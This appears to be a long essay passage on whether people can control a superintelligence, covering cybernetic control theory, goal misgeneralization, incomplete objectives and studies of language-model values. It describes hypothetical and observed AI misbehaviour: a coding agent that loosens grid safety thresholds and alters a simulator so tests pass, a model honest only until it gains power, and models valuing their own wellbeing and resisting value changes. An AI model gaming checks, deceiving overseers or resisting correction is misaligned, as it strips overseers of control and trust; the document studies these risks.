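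Yampolskiy regards the two middle types as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control. But nothing else guarantees them either. Chin and colleagues argue that nobody ever has absolute control, because any goal may prove unreachable, any control loop can fail and no system can counter every possible disturbance. Controlling a superintelligence would differ from controlling a thermostat in how likely failure was and how much damage it could do, and we can't infer either from the impossibility of perfect control.

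### Controlling an AI and controlling what people care about

Chin and colleagues are more interested in whether people keep control of what they ultimately care about, such as a reliable supply of food, than in whether people can constrain an AI, which is the subject of most writing about loss of control. People can lose one kind of control and keep the other. If people swamp the courts with AI-generated fake evidence, the courts may no longer be able to settle cases, even if every program did exactly what its user asked. People would then have lost control of something important without any AI gaining it. A town can also keep its drinking water clean without controlling an AI system in another country, if that system cannot reach the waterworks or has no reason to interfere with them.

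The town would be less secure if the other system were a superintelligence, which might find a way to reach the waterworks. People would then have to rely on steering the system, or on its having goals compatible with clean water. Even then, to protect the water they would need to know about the things that could affect it, but not what the system thinks about number theory.

### Feedback and feedforward

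Chin and colleagues give the example of keeping an office within two degrees of 20°C. A thermostat does this by feedback, which means measuring the result and correcting any error. It turns the heating on when the room gets too cold and off when the room is warm enough. It responds the same way whether the cause is snow, an open window or a broken door. Nobody had to predict any of these, and the thermostat has no information about which one happened.

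Feedforward means responding to the cause of an error before the error occurs. A heating system with a sensor on the outside wall could detect a cold front and warm the building before anyone inside felt a chill. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, use a cow as an example. If the cow's blood gets colder, a centre in its brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat, but this response to an error is only a reserve. When a stream of ice-cold air blows past the cow, nerves in the skin detect the cold, and the cow's brain temperature rises without falling first.

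Feedforward requires more knowledge than feedback. The designer has to know how much more heat the building loses for each degree the outside temperature falls, and the system can't correct for an open window, because its sensor measures only the outdoor temperature. Feedback can correct for causes that nobody thought of, but it can't be perfect, because it acts only after an error has occurred. Yampolskiy quotes Ashby on this point as evidence that AI is uncontrollable. A totally successful feedback regulator would keep the error at zero, and so would lose its only information about the disturbances. This rules out perfect regulation by feedback, but an office that drifts between 19 and 21 degrees is still under control.

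Feedback does, however, require knowing which way a correction will push the system. Whoever installs the thermostat has to know that the heater warms the room. If he wires the thermostat backwards, so that the heater comes on when the room is too warm, every correction will make the error larger. Overseers of an AI could make the same mistake. If they penalise a system whenever they catch it hiding something, they might make it more honest or better at hiding things, and they need to know which.

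### When feedback is enough

Feedback can replace prediction if controllers notice errors, correct them before they do serious harm, and can reverse any harm done in the meantime. A thermostat in an ordinary office meets these conditions. Each would be harder to meet with a system that was faster and more capable than its overseers.

Errors can go unnoticed even when nobody is hiding them. Chin and colleagues mention measurements that are distorted, too coarse or too late. A thermostat mounted just above a radiator will keep its own corner of the office at 20 degrees while people at the other end are cold. A superintelligence could also produce results that its overseers can't evaluate, or find that improving its reports is easier than improving its results. Overseers have the best chance with goals whose failure shows quickly and clearly. The knee patient from earlier can tell within months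 whether she walks without pain, but a harmful side effect of a new drug might take twenty years to appear.

Speed matters because errors can grow between inspections. An error that doubles every hour will be almost 17 million times larger after a day, so daily inspections may find it too late. This was Wiener's worry about the driver who hits the wall before he can brake. But overseers only have to keep up with a system's effects, which may be much slower than its thinking. A machine that thinks a million times faster than a person still has to wait for concrete to set. Overseers can also slow the effects down, for example by holding every payment for a day. Such delays would do little harm in some jobs but would make the system useless in others, such as defending a computer network against an attack in progress. Overseers could instead have another machine make the corrections, as the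 office manager does, but then they would have to trust that machine.

Some harm can't be reversed. An office manager who wants to prevent burst pipes has to know in advance that freezing water breaks them, which is a form of outcome prediction. She can still use feedback on the temperature as a warning when it nears zero, because the danger is gradual and she knows how it arises. Feedback on human extinction would be useless, since nobody would be left to act on it, and feedback on its early signs would help only if there were early signs and people recognised them.

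Control therefore doesn't require people to predict errors that they can detect in time and repair. But to avoid irreversible errors, they have to predict which outcomes are disastrous and what leads to them.

### Requisite variety

A controller must be able to correct errors as well as detect them. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good" Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems* that a thermometer doesn't regulate a room, because it only reports the temperature. In 1956, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby published his law of requisite variety, which relates the number of different responses a controller needs to the number of different disturbances it faces.

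Suppose a current carries a boat off course by a whole number of metres from 0 to 63, with every distance equally likely. The helmsman can make one correction, of 0, 8, 16, 24, 32, 40, 48 or 56 metres, so there are 64 disturbances and 8 responses. If he always uses the largest correction that doesn't overshoot, the boat ends up between 0 and 7 metres off course, which leaves 8 possible outcomes instead of 64. No policy could leave fewer, because at least 8 of the 64 drifts must share a correction, and different drifts with the same correction leave the boat in different places.

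Engineers usually express variety in bits, the number of yes-or-no questions it takes to pick out one possibility. Picking one of 64 equally likely drifts takes 6 bits, and picking one of 8 corrections takes 3. Cody, Shadab and colleagues (2022), in *Core and Periphery as Closed-System Precepts for Engineering General Intelligence*, write the law as

minimum variety of outcomes = variety of disturbances − variety of responses

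with a minimum of zero when the responses match or exceed the disturbances. In the boat's case, 6 bits minus 3 bits leaves 3 bits, or 8 outcomes.

The calculation assumes that the same response to different disturbances always gives different outcomes. A harbour wall that stopped the boat from drifting more than 7 metres would break this assumption, because there would be at most 8 outcomes even if the helmsman did nothing. Similarly, good insulation can keep an office warm with a weak heater. So besides adding responses, people can improve their control by making disturbances matter less, for example by restricting a chess program to legal moves.

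The law also counts outcomes without ranking them. If the channel leaves 10 metres of safe water on that side, all 8 of the helmsman's outcomes are acceptable, and further corrections would gain him nothing. Overseers who only want to keep a system within a broad range of acceptable outcomes may likewise need far fewer responses than the system has possible actions. But they must also be willing to use those responses. Chin and colleagues distinguish a controller's intrinsic variety, which is what it can do, from its effective variety, which is what it will do. An off switch adds nothing to effective variety if nobody would press it, for example because a hospital depends on the system.

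The boat also shows how much a controller has to know. The helmsman only needs to know which of eight 8-metre bands the drift falls into, which is 3 of the 6 bits in the exact drift. A theorem by Touchette and Lloyd generalises this. Each bit of information a controller gathers about a system lets it reduce the uncertainty about that system by at most one bit more than it could without that information. Yampolskiy cites the theorem as a limit on control, which it is, but it also allows a controller to know less if the disturbances are few or the target is wide.

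### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem is more modest than its usual summary, that a regulator needs a model of what it regulates as well as enough responses. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Law of Regulatory Models* gives this summary and describes the theorem as a stronger version of requisite variety.

They call a regulator optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are, and it is zero if the outcome is always the same. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator has one fixed response to each state of the system. By a model, they mean this mapping h from the system's states, S, to the regulator's responses, R.

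The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one response to the other could then make the more common outcome even more common. The outcomes would be less spread out, so their entropy would be lower, which is impossible because the regulator was already optimal. Hence all the responses it uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome. It can keep any one of them and drop the rest without doing worse, which leaves a single response for each state.

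The helmsman's rule is a model in this sense, because it assigns one correction to each drift. It contains nothing about tides or the shape of the seabed, and it gives the same correction for drifts of 8 and 15 metres. If every state of some system called for the same response, a regulator that always gave that response would also be a model of that system.

Ruffini (2025), in *The Algorithmic Regulator*, reports that critics have objected to the theorem's loose definitions of "model" and "goodness", and to a proof that does not clearly establish the claim in the title of Conant and Ashby's paper. By Conant and Ashby's measure of goodness, for example, a heating system that held the office at exactly 5 degrees all year would be perfect, because the temperature would never vary. Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some optimal regulators are not models, although they consider those unnecessarily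 complex.

### The internal model principle and the algorithmic regulator

Control engineers have a more exact result from the 1970s, the internal model principle. A controller must contain a copy of the process that generates a disturbance if it has to cancel that disturbance completely in the long run, even when the details of the controlled system change slightly. The principle applies to a certain kind of disturbance.

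For example, an office may lose heat through its walls at a constant rate. A controller that sets the heating in proportion to the error will settle slightly below 20 degrees, because zero error would mean zero heating. If it instead keeps adjusting the heating until the error is gone, it will reach exactly 20. It does this by adding up past errors, and because that sum stays constant once the error is gone, the heating can continue to match the constant heat loss. To cancel a heat loss that rises and falls every 24 hours, the controller would need a component that oscillates with the same period, but it would not need any information about what causes the cycle.

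So the internal model principle requires a fairly detailed model of the disturbances. But the classical result covers only linear systems, where doubling the cause doubles the effect, and only those whose rules stay the same over time. Ruffini notes that engineers have extended the principle to some nonlinear systems under further assumptions, but that no equally complete version exists for nonlinear systems in general. A superintelligence acting in human society would be far outside the range of the classical theorem. The theorem is also about cancelling disturbances perfectly, which overseers who could tolerate small errors would not need.

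Ruffini's own version dispenses with linearity. He treats the world and its regulator as two computer programs that exchange signals, and measures the complexity of any record by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. A good regulator makes the record of what happens simpler than it would have been without regulation. Let Δ be the number of bits it saves. Let M be the information that the world and the regulator share, which is the number of bits that knowing one of them saves in describing the other. If shorter programs are more probable in advance, then the probability of any particular pair of world and regulator, given the observed record, is at most

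C · 2^(M − Δ)

where C is a constant. Each bit by which the shared information falls short of Δ halves this limit. If a regulator saves 100 bits, the limit for a pair that shares only 90 bits is about a thousandth of the limit for a pair that shares all 100. So a regulator that works very well probably carries a lot of information about the world it regulates.

The algorithmic version requires the regulator to share some information with its world, though not necessarily to contain a copy of it. The result is probabilistic, so a successful regulator that shares little information with its world is unlikely but not impossible. Like the 1970 theorem, it has the weakness of measuring success by how simple the outcomes are, whether or not anyone wants them.

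### Whether people must model a superintelligence in full

Yampolskiy argues that people can't model superintelligent systems, "which Ashby showed is necessary for successful control". If modelling means reproducing the system's reasoning step by step, he is probably right that people can't, for the reason behind Vinge's principle. But none of these results requires that kind of modelling. The 1970 theorem requires a fixed response to each state, the internal model principle requires a copy of whatever generates the disturbances, and Ruffini's theorem makes it likely that a good regulator shares a certain amount of information with the world. A regulator can also consist of people together with their instruments and institutions, so the necessary knowledge doesn't have to be in anyone's head, just as most thermostat users can control a room's temperature without being able to describe how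 the thermostat works.

The results do support a weaker claim, that controllers must be able to tell apart situations that call for different responses. This requirement could still be very hard to meet. If two such situations look the same to controllers, they will respond to both in the same way and be wrong in at least one. Arvan's language model, which tells the truth only until it gains power, creates this problem. Its overseers could know almost everything else about it and still lack the one bit of information they need to tell it apart from an honest model.

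Yampolskiy also argues that a superintelligence would need to be able to create new knowledge to act safely in the real world, and that people could not limit what it creates without taking away the variety that safety requires. Chin and colleagues agree that there is a tension, since rules that force a system to fit in with others usually reduce the number of things it can do. But Yampolskiy's argument works only if every effective limit removes responses that the system needs for safety. A rule against ramming other boats takes away some of the helmsman's manoeuvres but leaves him all eight corrections. Limits differ in how much of the needed variety they remove, and nobody has shown that all the useful ones remove too much.

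### When an opponent chooses the disturbances

Conant and Ashby call the regulated system the regulator's "opponent", but their proof assumes a very passive one, whose states occur with frequencies that are fixed or change only slowly. This assumption suits a river current but not a saboteur, who chooses what to do based on how the controller can respond.

Suppose the saboteur can set the drift anywhere from 0 to 63 metres. If all the drifts were equally likely, the helmsman's average error after correction would be 3.5 metres. But the saboteur will choose a drift such as 7, 15 or 23 metres, which leaves the helmsman 7 metres off course every time. The saboteur can't push him any further off, because the helmsman has an adequate response to every drift in the range. A guarantee that covers every case therefore holds against a saboteur as well as a river. A safety system that fails in one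 in a million random situations will hardly ever fail by accident, but an opponent who finds such a situation can make it fail whenever he likes.

A clever saboteur would also look for disturbances that aren't on the list. He might cut the rudder cable, tamper with the instrument that measures the drift, or wait until the boat reaches a narrow part of the channel where 7 metres is too much. People could not calculate whether they had enough responses, because they would not know how many disturbances to count. This is the strongest argument that control requires prediction. To control a superintelligent opponent that was free to act in the world, overseers would need to anticipate kinds of attack they might be unable to imagine.

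A weaker party can still control a stronger opponent if the opponent has few enough options. A club player with a king and queen can beat Deep Blue every time if the machine has only its king left. The player can't predict Deep Blue's moves, but a king never has more than eight, and the player knows a good reply to each. It would be difficult to get a superintelligence into a comparable position and keep it there while leaving it enough freedom to be useful.

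Acting at random can also help the weaker side when its opponent can learn its habits, although the 1970 theorem implies that a regulator gains nothing by varying its responses at random. A customs officer who opens every tenth crate will never catch a smuggler who has noticed the pattern. If she instead rolls a fair ten-sided die for each crate and opens the crate if the die lands on one, each crate of contraband has a 10 per cent chance of being opened, however intelligent the smuggler is. After ten such crates, the chance that she has opened at least one is about 65 per cent. This works only if the smuggler cannot influence the die and the officer recognises contraband when she sees it.

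How much overseers need to know about a superintelligence therefore depends heavily on whether it is trying to defeat them. If it is not, feedback and a modest set of responses may deal with many of its mistakes. If it is, the overseers need safeguards that work whatever it does, and they can't rely on its past behaviour to show where those safeguards are weak.

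## Whether knowing a system's goals replaces predicting it

Whether a superintelligence is trying to defeat its overseers depends on its goals. If the overseers knew whether it was, they might not need to predict much else.

AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, shows the appeal of relying on a system's goals instead of predicting its actions. Spectators who couldn't guess its next move could still expect the move to bring it closer to winning, because they knew it played to win. The same was true of Deep Blue in chess. Likewise, an overseer who knew that a superintelligence was pursuing a good goal could expect good results without predicting any of its actions, and could be more confident the more capable the system was.

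Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call this argument "intriguing but fallacious". They argue that to use a system's goals to predict whether it will tend to bring about acceptable outcomes, one must already have made that prediction.

### Three views of what a goal is

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply by distinguishing three views of what a utility function is, and argue that the appeal to goals fails on each. A utility function gives each possible state of affairs a number, which is higher the more the system prefers that state.

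On the behavioural view, a utility function summarises what a system tends to do, so saying that rabbits desire carrots means that they tend to eat them. *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*, Kuhn's shorter restatement of the essay, finds this view in decision theory and active inference. Decision theory infers preferences from the bets a person would accept. Active inference, a theory of the mind, defines goals by the states a system tends to end up in. On this view, saying that an AI has no desire to hurt people implies that it doesn't tend to hurt them. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore call the appeal to goals circular, because a claim to know an AI's goals is already a claim to know how it will behave.

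One view is that a system learns its utility function in training. A program that learns chess, for example, comes to treat some positions as more desirable than others. People can find out what a chess program has learned by running it, but running a general system might be dangerous. They would then need a way to predict its behavior without running it.

On the hard-wired view, engineers build the utility function into the system. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that knowing such a function would solve the prediction problem. But they call hard-wired functions of the required kind "a technological fantasy", because the most promising systems have only the error function that training minimises. They see no reason to expect this to change soon.

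Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that a claim about a system's goals is itself a prediction. Knowing the goals is still useful if they are easier to find out than what the system will do.

### Goals as summaries of behaviour

Calling sugar soluble also summarises how it behaves, including in cases nobody has observed yet. But people can conclude that sugar is soluble after watching some lumps dissolve, and then predict that the next lump will too. In the same way, someone who has seen a rabbit eat carrots a hundred times can conclude that it likes them and predict that it will go round a fence to reach one. This reasoning would be circular only if the sole evidence for the goal were the behaviour that the goal is supposed to predict.

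Dennett developed this idea into an account of what goals and beliefs are. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. Taking the physical stance means calculating the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. Taking the design stance means following the program and assuming that nothing breaks. Taking the intentional stance means treating the machine as rational, crediting it with certain goals and information, and working out the best move given those. The best chess computers of 1971 were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance.

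Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argued that a system has beliefs in the fullest sense if we can predict it reliably and in detail by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. He held that whether a system has beliefs is an objective fact, but that only the success of such predictions can confirm it. If the same is true of goals, then saying that a system has a goal is a compact prediction of its behavior, which past evidence supports and later evidence can refute.

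*AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes a software character, run by a language model, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The character then behaved in complex ways that would be very hard to explain without mentioning the party. An observer who knew the goal could have expected a party without knowing whom the character would invite first. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, Dennett writes that the patterns people describe in terms of beliefs and desires persist despite variations that "might as well be considered random". Goals are therefore useful for predicting outcomes, because the prediction can hold even if many of the steps change.

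Dennett noted that people using the strategy may fail to predict a chess computer's exact move if they are weaker players than the computer, much as Vinge's principle implies.

Dennett also acknowledged a circularity, different from the one Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum have in mind. Observers infer desires from behaviour by assuming certain beliefs, and beliefs by assuming certain desires. If a mouse walks towards a cat, it may not have seen the cat, or it may not mind cats. For living things, Dennett avoided this circularity by relying on what the creature needs to survive, the regularities in its behaviour, and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well. For AI systems, which natural selection did not design, the nearest substitute is to assume that training gave them the goals their developers intended, but that assumption is what is in doubt.

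Without such an anchor, several goals may fit the same behaviour. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), a mathematical treatment of Dennett's idea, notes that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways. These interpretations may all fit the behaviour observed so far but lead to different predictions about what comes next. As *grokking the intentional stance* points out, applying an interpretation to new kinds of situation requires further assumptions about how the system works inside.

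Present language models may also not have much of a pattern to summarise. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), their beliefs depend far more on context than those of people or animals, and it is hard to tell whether a new prompt has changed what a model believes or only made it play a role. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) mentions inconsistent answers to different users as a reason to doubt that language models have beliefs at all, and treats the question as largely empirical.

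So the behavioural view isn't circular, but on that view a claim about a system's goals is only as reliable as the inference from how the system behaves in situations people have observed to how it would behave in others.

### Goals that a system has learned

That step failed in an experiment that Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The experiment is old for the field, and its agents were small networks that played video games, but the games were simple enough for the researchers to see exactly what went wrong.

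In the game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in random places, the agent still skilfully reached the end of the level but generally ignored the coin.

An observer who only counted coins might have missed this, because an agent that ignores coins will still run into many of them. A similar agent in *CoinRun* (2023) collected the coin in about 59 per cent of test levels, but a baseline agent did so in 55.5 per cent. The trained agent may have done slightly better because it had learned to avoid monsters, lava and getting stuck, rather than because it sometimes wanted coins.

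Langosco and colleagues also tested whether their agent was heading for the wall or just moving right, since both had led to the coin in training. They made the end wall permeable. The agent went through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall.

But another part of the same system had learned something different. These agents consist of an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates future reward and is used to train the actor. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no noticeable difference to its estimates. Asking for the system's learned goal therefore assumes that it had only one, when the developers had specified a coin, the critic gave high values to positions by the wall and the actor moved right.

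A system can also learn to pursue a subgoal for its own sake. In another game used by Langosco and colleagues, agents got a reward for every chest they opened, and each chest used up a key. During training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agents still went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of the keys were useless.

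These results support Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's claim that knowing a system's reward isn't the same as knowing its goal. But they also show that people can sometimes find out what a system has learned. The researchers thought of goals that would have led to the same behaviour in training, then built levels where those goals would lead to different behaviour. They didn't have to predict any of the agent's jumps, and nothing was at risk if it had learned the wrong goal.

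The agent went for the coin much more often when just 2 per cent of its training levels had the coin in a random place. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a later study that repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later sought coins anywhere in the level.

Both the test and the remedy require someone to think of the relevant alternatives. Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a substitute goal that correlates with the reward in training and is easier to learn, perhaps because the system gets feedback on it more often. They compare this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left them caring more about things like food and love. Knowing what kind of substitute to expect narrows the search, but a system that acts in the real world has many more possible goals than one that can only run and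 jump.

Harmless tests also can't distinguish some alternatives. Arvan's language model, for example, behaves differently from an honest one only once it has power. Kuhn's objection to running a system to learn its goals is strongest in such cases. Unless people can simulate that situation convincingly, they would need evidence from inside the model or from its training, and how good that evidence is for present models is an empirical question.

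### Goals that engineers write in

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede too much about hard-wired goals. In Wiener's example, the owner of the bottle factory knew what his machine was maximising, and he could still go bankrupt. Bellot and colleagues' observers knew the medical AI's goal but not its beliefs about the treatments, so they couldn't predict its choice. Knowing a system's goal lets people predict what it will do only if they also know what it believes and what it can do.

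In Go, the rules define winning, the board shows both players everything that matters, and players can only place stones. None of these conditions would hold for a superintelligence running a power company, which is easy to overlook when reasoning from AlphaGo.

Their claim that present systems have no hard-wired goals is also truer of some systems than of others. Programmers can write a scoring rule for positions directly into a chess program, and that rule is a hard-wired goal of a sort. The claim is about the large trained networks that seem most likely to lead to general intelligence, and it describes them fairly. But their only basis for forecasting that this will stay true is that they see no reason to expect a change, and some researchers are working on designs that would write the goals in.

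### Why a more capable system needs a more accurate goal

Suppose overseers know a system's goal, and the goal includes only things people value, but not all of them. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) studied what happens as a machine pursues such a goal further and further.

In their model, the state of the world has L attributes, and people are better off the more there is of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can increase only if another decreases. The machine's goal includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L. The machine keeps changing the world to score higher on those and gives the others no weight.

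Their example is a platform that recommends content. Its designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designer tells the system to maximise the sum of revenue and engagement. Suppose that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the platform starts out with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue or engagement. The system might then take it through these stages:

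| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | System's score | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The incomplete goal works very well up to the midway point, where the platform reaches its highest possible total, 20. After that, each gain in the system's score leaves the designer worse off overall. In the last step, the system gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being to raise its score by 0.14.

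Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute its goal leaves out must be at its minimum. Otherwise the machine would not have settled, because it could still score higher by reducing one of those attributes and using the freed resources to increase one its goal includes.

In the example, the damage stops when diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that people can end up worse off by any amount if two further conditions hold. The first is, roughly, that changing the world too far in any direction makes the result impossible or undesirable. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.

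This is why overseers can need greater accuracy as a system becomes more capable. A system that could move the platform only to the midway point would succeed with this goal, and its record would make the goal look good. A more capable system with the same goal would leave the designer worse off than before. Overseers who had correctly identified the goal and checked it against the weaker system's results would still be wrong about what the stronger one would do.

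The result depends on the system giving no weight to some of what people value. A goal that includes everything but gets the proportions wrong can do much better. If the system counted all four attributes but gave diversity and well-being half the weight of the other two, it would settle at about 6.3 each for revenue and engagement and 3.2 each for diversity and well-being. The total would be about 19, only 5 per cent below the best possible. The loss is small partly because the limit applies to the sum of squares, so raising an attribute uses up more of the limit the higher that attribute already is. If the limit applied to the sum of the attributes themselves, the same system would leave diversity and well-being at zero.

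The result also assumes that the goal never changes and that nothing restrains the machine. If the machine had to leave the omitted attributes as they were, every gain in its score would be a real gain, though this would be hard to ensure for attributes nobody has listed. People could also revise the goal along the way. A designer who checked the platform midway and stopped the system there would keep the full 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that regular revision can guarantee improvement if the machine doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Without the assumption about waste, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss in their model is to switch the machine off immediately.

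In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion by asking how much information a safe goal would have to contain. They consider fixed goals that judge only outcomes, not actions. In one example, a coding agent maintains an electricity grid's software and has the goal of reducing outages while passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a sufficiently capable agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the code still passes. An incompetent agent couldn't do this, because nobody would accept its changes to the code.

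In the simplest version of their model, every outcome is either safe or unsafe, and the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes the agent will be able to bring about. Let q be the fraction of outcomes that are safe, p the probability that any given outcome is attainable, and v the probability of a safe result that the designer wants. The goal must then contain at least

(1/p) × [v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))]

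bits of information about what the designer values. The part in square brackets grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The factor 1/p is there because the agent needs a long list of safe outcomes if most of them will turn out to be unattainable.

Suppose one outcome in a hundred is safe, one in a million is attainable, and the designer wants a 90 per cent chance of safety. Specifying the goal then takes at least about 5.5 million bits, or 0.7 megabytes, no more than a digital photograph. Marklund and colleagues expect the true requirement to be prohibitive, because describing a single outcome might take terabytes and the list might include millions or billions of outcomes. But their formula depends on how rare safe outcomes are, which nobody has measured, and not on how long it takes to describe one.

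The formula also assumes that learning whether one outcome is safe reveals nothing about any other. But someone who knows that people hate one blackout can guess that they would hate another. Marklund and colleagues therefore prove a second version, which groups together outcomes that people value equally, and argue that the requirement would probably still be very large. It could be much smaller if people's values followed a few general rules that covered many groups.

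Their conclusion about capability does not depend on the exact figure. They prove that, however little information the designer provides, there is generally some goal and some capability limit with which an agent does better than one acting without any information. A goal that would be disastrous in a superintelligence may therefore be useful in a weaker system.

### Which facts about goals would be enough

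Overseers don't need to know everything about a system's goals to predict that outcomes will stay acceptable. A knee patient needs to know that her surgeon won't sacrifice her ability to walk for another goal, but she doesn't need to know whether the surgeon would rather be sailing.

So the most useful thing to know about a system is what it won't sacrifice. If overseers knew that the grid agent would never loosen a safety threshold or tamper with a test, they could rule out the blackout in the example without knowing much about its other goals. They could also rely on a system that left alone whatever its goal didn't mention, or one that stopped when the results were good enough. For example, the platform would have been fine if the system had stopped at a score of 10.

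Each of these facts has to hold in the situations the system will face, including those that arise only because it has become powerful. The overseers also need to know enough about its beliefs and abilities, because an agent that would never knowingly loosen a safety threshold could still do so by mistake.

Much of what people are likely to learn first about a system's goals would not be enough. They can know the objective they specified without knowing which goal the system learned, as the coin example shows. Good behaviour in training is compatible with several goals that would lead to different behaviour later. Knowing that a system values something good isn't enough either. The recommendation system valued engagement, which its designer also cared about, but it did damage by pursuing engagement and revenue at the expense of everything else.

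People may know a system's goal completely and still have no control over it. A club chess player facing a much stronger opponent knows that the opponent is trying to win, but he can predict only that he will lose, not which moves will beat him.

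## How well the goals of present AI systems can be found out

No engineer wrote a goal into GPT-4o or Claude. People have to infer what a present language model pursues, as Langosco and colleagues did with their CoinRun agent. But people can also ask a language model questions, which they couldn't do with that agent.

### What models choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which of two states of the world they would prefer. The study used 500 descriptions of states, for example that the model receives a pet parrot, or that AIs gain the legal right to own property. Each prompt offered two of them, labelled A and B, and allowed only the letter as an answer. Because a model may favour whichever option comes first, the researchers asked in both orders and combined the answers into a probability.

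They then looked for a set of utilities that would explain the choices. They used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as varying from one occasion to the next around an average μ, with variance σ². The probability that the language model prefers x to y is then

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the average for x is one unit higher than for y, and both variances are 0.5, the language model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. Fitting means adjusting the averages and variances until the predicted probabilities come as close as possible to the observed ones.

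No set of average utilities can match all the choices of a model that prefers a parrot to a cat, a cat to a dog and a dog to a parrot. But Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in less than 1 per cent of the triples they sampled from the largest models, and utilities generally fitted the choices of larger models better. They concluded that language models develop coherent values as they get larger.

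They also looked for subgoals. They used 20 scenarios in which a starting situation could lead to a good or a bad ending, with different probabilities. Larger models tended to value the starting situations according to where they were likely to lead, and this pattern disappeared when the probabilities were unrealistic. So these models seem to value some things as means. This doesn't show what they value for its own sake, since an ending in one scenario could be a means to something else.

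The values fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny preferring one country's people to another's if asked directly. Larger models were also less willing to accept changes to their values, though Mazeika and colleagues say this does not show that present models actively resist such changes.

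The exchange rates need more caution than the rankings. To calculate them, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of N units of each good:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

Suppose that a is 0.5 for both American and Japanese lives, that all the variances are 0.5, and that one Japanese life scores 1.15 units higher than one American life. Ten American lives then score the same as one Japanese life, because 0.5 × ln(10) is about 1.15. Given a choice between one life of each kind, the model would choose the Japanese one about 87 per cent of the time. If a change to the prompt reduced that to 79 per cent, the exchange rate would fall from ten to about five, but the ranking would stay the same.

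The way a question is presented can change the values a model expresses. *Randomness, Not Representation*, a 2025 study of cultural values, varied only the presentation of its questions, for instance by listing the answers in descending instead of ascending order. It reported large shifts, both in models' survey answers and in their choices between versions of a cover letter. In October 2026, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* reported a similar problem in measuring the effects of training. The study trained models on different mixtures of opinions and measured how far their agreement with various statements changed. Listing the answers in reverse order usually reversed the direction of the change. A researcher who tried only one order could have concluded that training made a model agree more with the statements, when the other order would have shown it agreeing less.

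These results count more against questionnaires with a scale of answers than against the method of Mazeika and colleagues, who offered the model two options and swapped their order. Their results also held when they translated the prompts into seven languages, reworded them or put unrelated text in front. But in every variation the model was still answering a question about its preferences.

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models make the same kind of choice while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and also with no task. The models compared 50 outcomes, ranging from money and the lives of animals to nuclear war, and could reason briefly before answering.

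The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with any two rankings agreeing at 0.96 on average, where 1 means identical rankings. But about 61 per cent of the outcomes moved by a statistically significant amount between at least two tasks. The order was least stable for animals, human lives and the model's own survival, and most stable for world events.

Trhlik and colleagues also set the utility of "no change" at zero and divided the utility of one outcome by that of another. Across the five contexts, the largest ratio for the median pair of outcomes was 2.47 times the smallest. A few pairs shifted by a factor of more than a hundred, possibly because ratios become enormous when the divisor is close to zero, so the median is more informative than the extremes. The rate at which models traded money for human lives still nearly doubled between contexts.

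Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification against preventing one death in each of seven world regions, and its ranking depended on what it was writing. When writing a school essay, it ranked preventing self-modification higher for six of the regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video blog, and for none in the other three contexts.

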